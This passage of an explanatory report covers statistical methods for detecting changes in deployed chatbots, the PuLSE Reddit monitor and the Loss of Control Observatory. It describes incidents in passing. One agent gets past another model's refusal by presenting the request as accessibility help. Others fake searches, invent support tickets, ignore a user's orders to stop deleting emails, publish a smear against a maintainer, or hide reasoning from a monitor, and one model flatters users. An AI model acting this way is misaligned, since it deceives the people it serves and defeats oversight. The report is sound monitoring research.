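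One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a teacher had built for a high school class. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July. The new finds showed activity before and after the period the first report covered. The search also raised a privacy problem, even though machines had written the records, because one public log contained somebody's private access key. Researchers would have to remove the key before sharing the data.

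Searching for known names and phrases efficiently finds more of the same agents, but it misses any that wrote differently, so nobody can work out from these sites what proportion of OpenAI's agents behaved like this. Close reading has the same limit in any large collection. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered 183,420 posts for their study of scheming, far more than a small team could read in full.

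The wiki is also weak evidence of a behavioural regression. The agents were taking part in an evaluation rather than running in a deployed service. The posts establish what these agents did in May and June, but they include no comparable record of how earlier models behaved on the same tasks, so an older version might have done the same.

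## How many conversations does it take to detect a change, and how long does that take?

To show that a behaviour has become more common, an observer needs records from both before and after the change, which the German wiki lacked. The number of conversations needed depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is and how much its rate has changed.

### The chance of seeing a behaviour at all

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a share p of its conversations, and an observer reads n of them, chosen at random. Each conversation has a chance of 1 − p of not showing the behaviour, so the chance that none of them shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

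1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000 (p = 0.1%), someone who reads 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of finding an example, and someone who reads 3,000 has a 95% chance. Under the rule of three, an observer needs about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Conversely, an observer who reads n conversations without finding an example can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

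In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had several OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. In a sample of that size, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The failures they tracked varied in frequency by four orders of magnitude, so no single sample size suits them all. If 300 conversations are enough to find the most common failure, the rarest may take three million.

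Most tests are too small to catch very rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. By the formula, the chance of seeing it is just under 10%, and raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million conversations.

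### Telling two rates apart

Suppose the rate of a behaviour rises from p₁ in the old version to p₂ in the new one. A standard approximation for the number of conversations an observer needs from each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 comes from the conventional requirements that the test raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (5% significance) and detect a real change of this size 80% of the time (80% power).

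For a rise from 1% to 3%, the top of the fraction is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039 and the bottom is 0.02² = 0.0004. The formula gives about 765 conversations per version. The observer would expect about eight examples of the behaviour from the old version and 23 from the new one.

| Change in rate | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 765 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |
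| 0.01% to 0.03% | 78,500 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |

The size of the gap matters most because the formula squares it. A behaviour that triples from 0.01% takes about 100 times as many conversations to detect as one that triples from 1%.

These figures assume that the observer classifies every conversation correctly. Suppose an LLM judge catches 80% of real examples and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary conversations. The rise from 1% to 3% would then appear as one from about 2.8% to 4.3%, and the number of conversations needed per version would grow from 765 to about 2,200.

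### How many posts a change produces

The public doesn't draw random samples. Users see every conversation between them but post very few, so the expected number of posts is

posts per day = conversations per day × rate of the behaviour × share of occurrences that someone posts

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and an update introduces a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of them. The behaviour then occurs 100,000 times a day. If users post about one occurrence in 10,000, it produces ten posts a day.

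Those ten posts have to stand out from complaints that would have appeared anyway. Suppose there are normally 20 similar posts a day. If people post independently, the standard deviation of the daily count (the typical size of chance swings) is about the square root of 20, or 4.5. Ten extra posts are then 2.2 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a day that high about eight times a year, so one such day is weak evidence of a change. After four days, the excess is 40 posts and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 80, or 8.9. The excess is then 4.5 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce.

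The excess grows in proportion to time, but the noise grows only with the square root of time, so a change becomes easier to detect the longer posts are collected. Rarer behaviours take much longer to detect. If the same behaviour appeared in 0.01% of conversations, it would add one post a day, and the excess would take 400 days to reach 4.5 standard deviations.

In practice, people copy one another, which makes the counts noisier. If the normal posts arrived in groups of five, because each original complaint prompted four more, the standard deviation would be 10 a day instead of 4.5. Reaching the same certainty would take 20 days instead of four. Background volume also varies. Dai and colleagues counted a median of 107 posts a day in the main ChatGPT community on Reddit, but about 700 a day in the week after GPT-5's release.

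The number of posts alone also doesn't determine the rate of a behaviour. Ten posts could come from 100,000 occurrences, or from 10,000 that users were ten times as likely to post about. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of real events. It compares groups of people and assumes a limit on how much this ratio varies between them. If a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

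The same reasoning applies to a model before and after an update. If posts about a behaviour rise by 75% and posts per occurrence rise by no more than 25%, the behaviour has become at least 40% more common. The assumed 25% limit is the weak point, because people's readiness to post can change too.

### Why well-chosen prompts matter more than many prompts

A developer can run far more test prompts than a person could read, but the number helps only if some of the prompts can trigger the fault. The overall rate of a behaviour is

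p = a × f

where a is the share of prompts of the affected kind and f is how often the model fails on them. If an offline evaluation contains no prompts of that kind, a is zero, p is zero, and the chance of seeing the fault is zero for any n. Another million mathematics questions would not have shown OpenAI that GPT-4o was praising people for stopping their medication.

Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 involves someone who has stopped taking medication. The old version of a model praises the decision in 5% of these cases and the new version in 50%. Across all conversations, the rate of such praise rises from 0.005% to 0.05%, and detecting this reliably would take a random sample of about 21,000 conversations from each version. A developer who had thought of the problem could write 100 prompts about stopping medication and expect about 50 bad answers from the new version, compared with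 five from the old. The developer could run that test before release, so there would be no detection lag.

Running the same prompts more often helps up to a point. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, even when that chance was tiny. The highest chance rose predictably as they drew more prompts, so they could extrapolate from the ten highest in a small test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send, so it can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the test.

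Developers can reduce this problem by using prompts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They argue that this largely reduces the problem of coverage to running enough conversations and reliably spotting the failures in them.

In a retrospective test, the method would have revealed before GPT-5.1's release that the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It later predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real service. A developer can therefore test enough of the right prompts and still get the rate badly wrong.

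Prompts that are old or of the wrong type cause similar errors. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, to predict ChatGPT's failure rates. Their prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest.

For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which the developer includes more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. If a filter could pick out the 1% of conversations that contain all the failures, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would appear once in 100,000 of the filtered ones. The developer would then need to test 300,000 conversations instead of 30 million. But someone has to know enough about the failure to build the filter.

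### Monitoring day after day

The sample sizes above are for a single comparison. An observer who doesn't know when a change will come has to keep checking, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how the chance of a false alarm grows when doctors repeatedly test the accumulating results of two equally good treatments. At a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% after ten tests, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. If testing continues forever, a false alarm is certain. False alarms are even more likely when each daily test uses only that day's data, because the results are then independent, and the chance of at least one within 100 days is over 99%.

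Companies that run A/B tests are also tempted to check the results every day and stop when they seem significant. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call the usual statistics "wholly unreliable" under those conditions. Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter significance threshold at each look, about 1% instead of 5% for ten looks. This requires fixing the number of looks in advance, which is awkward for a service that may run for years.

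#### The CUSUM rule

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, was designed for continuous monitoring. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's score)

The score is the logarithm of how much more probable today's result would be if the change had happened than if it had not. For posts that average 20 a day before a change and 30 a day after it, this works out as 0.405 × posts − 10. A day with 24 posts or fewer lowers the total, and a day with 25 or more raises it. The observer sounds an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 6.9. In this invented run, the change happens on day 3:

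| Day | Posts | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | +2.57 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 28 | +1.35 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 33 | +3.38 | 7.30 (alarm) |

The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, and it keeps false alarms to about one in 1,000 days or fewer. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an approximation for the average delay:

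delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / D

D is the average daily score after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is 2.16, so the delay is about 6.9 / 2.16, or 3.2 days. When the change is this large, allowing only one false alarm in 10,000 days adds about one day to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the update added one post a day instead of ten, D would be only 0.025 and the delay would be about 280 days.

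Any threshold trades detection speed against false alarms. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see on a graph. CUSUM detected the rise 60 observations later. A lower threshold would have detected it sooner but also set off a false alarm at observation 112.

#### Anytime-valid tests

CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen, but it will raise one if it runs long enough. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, however often the observer looks. They can be understood as bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

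Suppose the old version shows a behaviour in 1% of conversations, and a bettor with a stake of 1 suspects that the rate is now 3%. Each new conversation with the behaviour multiplies the stake by 3% / 1% = 3. Each one without it multiplies the stake by 97% / 99%, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 1%, these gains and losses balance exactly, and the bettor can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee:

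P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the bettor declares a change when the stake reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the bettor checks after every conversation for years. After six examples in 200 conversations, the stake is about 14. A seventh example in the next conversation would triple it, and the bettor would declare a change.

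If the rate has risen to 3%, the alarm comes after roughly 250 conversations on average. This is far fewer than 765 per version, mainly because the example treats the old rate as already known. The test itself can also reduce the number needed. In simulated survey experiments, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) found in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that tests of this kind often reduced the average sample by more than 25% compared with a fixed design.

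Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built such a test for chatbots in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. It gives the same prompts to an old and a new version, scores the answers for toxicity, and trains a small neural network to place better bets as the scores come in. They tried it on three open models that they had retrained to remove the safety training. Hundreds of prompts were often enough to detect the change. For the altered versions closest to the originals, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

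They had chosen prompts likely to provoke toxic answers, so this result concerns a change they anticipated. Their test also lets the user set a tolerance for differences too small to matter. Without one, a long enough test would flag even a trivial difference in toxicity scores.

Detecting that something has changed can require much less model output than detecting a particular behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model's weights changes which one it favours. The researchers tried the method on 131 commercial services and needed only one word or word fragment per answer. A positive result doesn't show whether the model's values have shifted or whether anyone would mind the change.

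Anytime-valid tests can also monitor public reports, as PuLSE does with Reddit posts. Dai and colleagues applied such a test to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. But the researchers already knew which illness to count. They suggest that doctors' early case reports could have pointed to it at the time. Similarly, a vivid screenshot can show which chatbot behaviour to count.

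To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 100 behaviours, the bettor has to wait until a stake reaches 2,000, rather than the 20 needed for a single behaviour. Because a winning stake grows exponentially, this takes only about 2.5 times as many conversations.

All these methods need a stable baseline of normal behaviour, which deployed services seldom provide. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring these services with alarms such as CUSUM, but points out that conversations depend on one another and that users, tools and information sources change as well as models. An alarm may therefore reflect a change in what people ask rather than in the model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although changes to system prompts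 may explain part of this.

### Which changes favour the public, and which the laboratory

The public has the advantage when a change is common, visible and sudden. Common, visible changes produce more posts because more people encounter them and a larger share of those people post. Sudden changes are easier to detect because observers usually compare today's posts with recent ones. In the invented example, an overnight rise from 20 to 30 posts a day puts one week's total 3.7 standard deviations above the previous week's. If the same rise took 100 days, each week's total would exceed the previous one by only about 0.3 standard deviations, and a week-by-week comparison would almost certainly miss it. Users also don't have to anticipate a fault to notice it, so they can find faults the developer has no test for.

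Subtle changes are easier to detect in laboratory tests than from what users post. Suppose a chatbot used to favour each side of a political dispute half the time and now favours one side 52% of the time. Users would see no obvious fault to post about. A developer could detect the shift with about 9,800 answers from each version, collected and graded automatically before release, but only if its tests covered that dispute.

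A laboratory that anticipates a rare change also has an advantage, because it can write prompts that trigger it. The exception is a failure so shocking that most people who see it report it. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs in one of every 10 million conversations happens ten times a day. If users post one in ten of those failures, about one public example appears each day, while a developer who tests a million random conversations will probably find none.

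## Can public posts be monitored automatically for changes?

One public example a day is of little use unless somebody finds it among thousands of unrelated posts. Two research teams have built software to find such examples. PuLSE, from the University of California, Berkeley, tracks topics in ChatGPT's main Reddit community and raises an alert when discussion of one grows. It can pick up topics that nobody listed beforehand. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches X only for screenshots of AI systems that deceive or disobey their users, and judges the evidence for each case.

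### How PuLSE turns posts into topics

Dai and colleagues developed PuLSE for their study of the Reddit community r/ChatGPT. They collected 137,154 posts written by 89,346 people between December 2022 and November 2025.

Software can't count topics without a list of them, and a list written in 2022 would probably have left out people falling in love with a chatbot. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns a list of topics from the posts themselves:

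1. An embedding model converts each post into a long series of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The autoencoder learns a set of features and describes each post as a mixture of them. It then tries to rebuild the post's numbers from that mixture.
3. It may use only a few features for each post, which is what "sparse" means. In the main analysis the limit was four out of 128. This pushes each feature towards a theme that recurs in many posts, such as login problems or songwriting.
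4. A language model reads posts in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it.

A post thanking ChatGPT for help with anxiety might score 0.7 on a therapy feature, 0.4 on a gratitude feature and zero on nearly everything else. The quality of the whole set of features depends on how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals:

error = Σ(post − rebuilt post)² / Σ(post − average post)²

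An error of 0 means the autoencoder rebuilds every post perfectly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than using the average post every time. Dai and colleagues again found a therapy theme when they repeated the analysis with two older methods of grouping text, so the topic does not depend on this technique.

### What changed after GPT-4o's release

The researchers first looked back over all three years. They set aside 42 features that were too general, too rare or only about images and product releases, and had a language model decide which of the remaining 86 applied to each post. For each topic, they then fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

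share of posts on day t = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is the change in the line's slope on that date. Before the release, the "max" term is zero, so γⱼ has no effect. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and accepted a bend if it appeared in at least half of the fits.

Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to grow faster on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Among posts describing how ChatGPT had helped someone, the share about mental health rose from 14% before that date to 41% after it, while the share about productivity stayed at about 23%.

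The 13 May date is imprecise because the neighbouring releases on the list were on 10 January and 30 July. A rise that began in April or early June would probably also have shown up as a bend on 13 May. ChatGPT's memory feature, which could plausibly make people feel known by the chatbot, arrived in April 2024 and was not on the list. Dai and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

Posts also depend on what people think is worth posting. The share about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% over the three years, but it is unlikely that people were giving up on ChatGPT for writing code. Dai and colleagues suggest that such uses had become too ordinary to mention. Therapy posts may have grown partly because people became more willing to discuss something they were already doing.

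Even if more people did turn to ChatGPT for comfort, that would be a change in how people use the model. Someone who writes that ChatGPT got them through a bad month is describing a use, and perhaps a good one. The trend in posts can give a researcher a reason to look for a value shift, but to establish one, they would have to show that GPT-4o answered such people differently from its predecessor, for instance by endorsing plans that the older model questioned.

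Monitoring public posts can also show how much a behaviour matters to people. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, at least 30.5% of complaints about the new model involved emotional support or attachment. An OpenAI study cited by Dai and colleagues had found that these subjects made up only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT. A company that looked only at usage volume could easily have underestimated the reaction.

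### When PuLSE raises an alert

To find out whether anyone could have seen the trend at the time, Dai and colleagues fed the same posts to PuLSE in date order. PuLSE runs two kinds of test, both anytime-valid, so daily checking does not inflate the false alarm rate. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that nothing important has changed:

- **The accuracy test** assumes that error on new posts ≤ 1.05 × error on the posts used for training. PuLSE rejects this when people begin to write about things that its features describe badly. It then raises an alert, learns a new set of features from all the posts so far, and lets the researchers see which topics have appeared or vanished.
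- **The topic test** assumes that a topic's average level in new posts ≤ 1.05 × its average level before tracking began. PuLSE rejects this, and raises an alert, when it has enough evidence that the topic has grown by more than 5%.

The researchers allowed PuLSE a 10% chance of ever raising a false alert across all the topics it tracks, so it needs stronger evidence for each topic when it tracks more of them.

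PuLSE learned its first features from posts up to 23 March 2023. The accuracy test then called for new ones only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025, so the community's topics changed fairly slowly. For the topic test, the researchers picked out the feature closest to therapy in each set, along with a few others. The alerts depended on how many topics PuLSE was tracking:

| Topic | Features learned in | Alert if tracked alone | Alert with 3 topics | Alert with 64 topics |
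|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | April 2024 | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | April 2024 | 8 March 2025 | 11 April 2025 | 29 May 2025 |
| Gratitude towards ChatGPT | September 2023 | 25 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | September 2023 | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
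| AI consciousness and sentience | September 2023 | 1 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 7 May 2025 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise 29 October 2024, which is 169 days after GPT-4o's release and almost six months before the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users.

One objection is that Dai and colleagues chose the therapy topic by hand, already knowing what had happened. The table partly addresses this, because an observer who tracked all 64 topics without knowing what to look for would still have had the therapy alert by 17 December. But they would also have received alerts about other topics that had grown, including some that seem positive, such as gratitude towards ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues do not report the total number of alerts, so it is unclear whether anyone would have singled out the one about therapy.

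Feature quality is a more serious problem. The March 2023 set already included a feature about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it never produced an alert, even when PuLSE tracked nothing else. Dai and colleagues think it described later posts about therapy too poorly. With the September 2023 features and 64 topics, the closest match would have raised its alert on 30 May 2025, a month after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. The early alert therefore depended on the better features PuLSE learned in April 2024, just before GPT-4o came out.

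The alert would also have been less new than the study's abstract implies. The abstract places it months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the emotional effects of its product. But the appendix notes that OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o had a section on emotional reliance, based on language that suggested users were forming a bond with the model. On 25 October, four days before the alert, The Washington Post ran an article about people using chatbots for therapy. PuLSE could have added evidence of growth, since most press coverage at the time consisted of personal stories.

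PuLSE works best for detecting slow trends. Its researchers do not report whether it would have caught the April 2025 update within days, and a few days of posts would have given it little data. They now update their results daily on a public site, so future alerts will be dated before anyone knows the outcome. This is a much fairer test than rerunning PuLSE on old posts.

### How the observatory finds incidents

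Reddit posts usually describe an experience in the user's own words. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who built the observatory's prototype, wanted evidence of what the model had done, so they required posts to include an image or a link to a shared conversation. Posts also had to mention AI and contain either a word connected with scheming, such as "lie" or "bypass", or an expression of alarm, such as "yikes". The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

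| Stage | What happened | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Keywords and an attached image or link | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | An LLM judge scored the evidence from 0 to 9 and kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Removal of duplicates | Software and a final review merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

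The screening model was told to keep anything doubtful, and the LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to be sceptical. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an innocent explanation must be less plausible than a sinister one. In one incident, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for a Claude Code agent, which then got the transcript by presenting the request as help for people with hearing impairments. In another, Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

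The judge's instructions are to exclude or heavily penalise jokes, memes, complaints about political bias, and conversations in which the user seems paranoid or conspiratorial. These rules make sense in a search for scheming, but with them the monitor would miss much of the public evidence about Grok's political replies and GPT-4o's flattery. A monitor for value shifts could use the same stages, but it would need a different rubric.

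### How reliable is the judge?

Two experts scored 52 posts on the same scale to test the judge. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest among nine models.

This does not show that Claude judges such posts better than a person. Averaging two experts' scores cancels out some of their errors, so the consensus is easier to match than either expert alone. The team also picked Claude because it did best on these 52 posts, and a model chosen this way usually does a little worse on new posts.

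A bigger difficulty is that credible incidents are rare. Only about 0.5% of the posts that passed screening scored 5 or more. If the judge wrongly gave scores that high to just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 incidents would be false. A test on 52 posts cannot rule this out, because even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The researchers read many of the highest-scoring cases themselves, but they do not estimate how many of the 895 a careful human check would confirm.

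The total is also sensitive to the cutoff score of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so only 182 would have remained if the judge had scored every incident one point lower.

### Does the rise mean that models got worse?

The study's most widely reported result is that incidents became much more common. Its two comparison series grew far less over the same months:

| Series | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 9 February–12 March 2026 | Growth |
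|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that people were just complaining more about AI. The rise also remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the daily volume of both kinds of post.

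However, neither series measures how much people were using agents. An agent that can delete files or send emails has far more opportunities to disobey its user than a chatbot that only answers questions. OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents, appeared in November 2025, one month into the study, and new agentic models from several companies followed. If people ran 4.9 times as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, the count would have risen just as much without any model becoming less obedient. People may also have given agents riskier work. An expert quoted in the news site Common Dreams' coverage of the study blamed "hyperbolic marketing" for encouraging this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, or a greater readiness to report, could explain the increase.

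Nobody can rank models by incident count, because only the companies know how many sessions their models run. If one agent produces 60 incidents in six million sessions and another produces 20 in one million, the first has three times as many incidents, but the second misbehaves twice as often, at 20 per million sessions against 10. A regression in one model would also be hard to spot in a total that combines every developer's products, unless the model's rate of use was stable before and after an update.

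### Duplicates and fakes

A single dramatic story can distort a count of posts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one event, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed duplicates in three stages. They first grouped posts with similar wording, which left 809 groups. They then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days and had at least slightly similar wording, which left 690. Finally, they reviewed the larger groups and corrected mistakes. For example, six posts about Claude deleting data turned out to describe six separate events.

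Some of the corrections look wrong. The review split a group of five posts about the programming service Replit into five incidents. But according to the study's descriptions, one post was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and another was a follow-up to an earlier codebase wipe. A third was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, before the study period began. The study calls this stage a manual review but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. A handful of such errors hardly affects a total of 698, but they show how an old incident can be counted as new when somebody posts about it again.

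Fakes are harder to measure. The judge can reject a screenshot that looks implausible or comes with an advertisement, but it cannot recognise a well-made forgery. Outsiders could check the strongest case in the collection. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and when the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The proposal and the post were both public, and Shambaugh wrote his own account. The researchers could not verify another case, a screenshot that seemed to show Claude hiding its reasoning from a model assigned to summarise it. A steady proportion of fakes would not affect the 4.9-fold rise, but the proportion may have grown as rogue agents became a popular subject.

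### The observatory's later figures

The observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The newspaper's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) adds that the observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same data, includes the observatory's warning that the figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems.

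The new figures are hard to reconcile with the old ones. If July's total was a little over 300 and almost double June's, June had between 150 and 200 cases. InternetUA describes the latest two months, apparently June and July, as the highest on record. But the original study had found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so June could be a record only if the observatory had changed its method or threshold in between. July's total is therefore comparable with June's, but not with the figures from the spring.

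Even the highest of these totals is small compared with the tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining, according to a September Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Some of those episodes may come from tests rather than ordinary use, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

### Why incident databases are a poor guide to change

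Older collections of AI failures rely mainly on the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from press articles and listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards as of September 2026. When newspapers covered the observatory's July figures, the monitor combined more than 300 cases into a single incident, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The monitor also has an entry for a speech in which China's security minister warned about AI.

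The AI Incident Database is more selective and accepts submissions from the public. AI Incident Database (2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, the first of which concerns an event at Meta on 18 March, at least six weeks before the entry was added. Atherton (2025) explains in a roundup of the previous autumn's entries that some events had come to light late and that editors had processed others after a delay. Such delays do little harm to a historical record, but they make the database too slow to catch a bad update in its first week.

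Besides being slow, the AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI and every kind of harm, so a reader can count its entries by category but cannot use them to follow one chatbot over time. Incident 1697, which the database featured on its front page, is about a former police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. This is a serious abuse of an AI system, but the entry contains no information about whether any model has changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their own incidents in the database, because few of the cases had the injury or human drama that attracts reporters.

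### A reporting system built for the purpose

Doctors faced a similar problem with vaccines. One patient who falls ill after an injection proves nothing, but a cluster of similar illnesses may reveal a side effect. In the United States, patients can therefore report what happened to them to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS, and officials look for illnesses that appear more often than expected. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, by Dai and colleagues, proposes the same arrangement for AI. It has three parts:

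1. **Individual reporting.** People affected by a particular system describe specific experiences with it. For ChatGPT, a report might consist of a transcript and a note on what was wrong.
2. **Aggregation for evaluation.** Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, for example whether it has begun to praise people for stopping their medication.
3. **Action that depends on the evaluation.** Certain results lead to certain steps, such as a return to the previous version and an inquiry into why the company's tests missed the fault.

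Such a scheme differs from an incident database in tying every report to one system, so a rise in similar reports can point to a change in that system. It also differs from flaw disclosure, in which outsiders report individual defects for a company to fix, sometimes for a reward. Flaw disclosure works well when one report can demonstrate the fault. But a chatbot that has become slightly too agreeable may never give an answer that is clearly a defect on its own, and the problem would appear only in many reports taken together.

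Dai and colleagues use the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to show what is lost when a regulator handles complaints individually. The Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or legislation. A single VAERS report is no more conclusive than a single complaint, but officials study the reports together, which has led to the discovery of several vaccine side effects.

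Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on X did the same job informally for GPT-4o's flattery. Reddit threads about people with "spiritual delusions", by contrast, consisted of long personal stories and brought no comparable response from OpenAI. They acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix, so the comparison is weak evidence that the difference between the two sites mattered.

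It is hard to decide who should run such a scheme. OpenAI could attach the exact model version to every ChatGPT report and divide the number of reports by the number of conversations, which neither PuLSE nor the observatory can do, but it could also ignore an embarrassing result. A charity or government body would be more independent, but it would know little beyond what people chose to submit and could not withdraw a model. A large customer could also run the scheme. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' reports about an AI tool for writing medical notes, and can report recurring errors to the supplier or warn its own staff.

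A purpose-built form would not remove the bias in who reports. People would still file more reports after a news story, so the administrators might have to check a sample of cases. If a chatbot's values shifted, for example from one side of a political dispute towards the middle, one group of users might report a regression and another an improvement, and an organised campaign could send thousands of reports. Counting the reports would show that people disagreed, but the administrators would need the transcripts to find out whether the answers had changed.

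Dai and colleagues know of no widely used public scheme of this kind for AI. The closest precedents they describe gathered data on other algorithms. Mozilla asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. FairFare, which collects pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, gave drivers figures to use in organising and led to legislation.

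## How is an audit designed to confirm that a deployed model has changed?

A reporting scheme can show that many people think a chatbot has changed. Finding out whether its answers have changed requires an audit, a planned study in which someone asks the chatbot the same questions under controlled conditions and compares the results. Researchers had worked out the main audit designs years before ChatGPT appeared.

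### Five designs from research on discrimination

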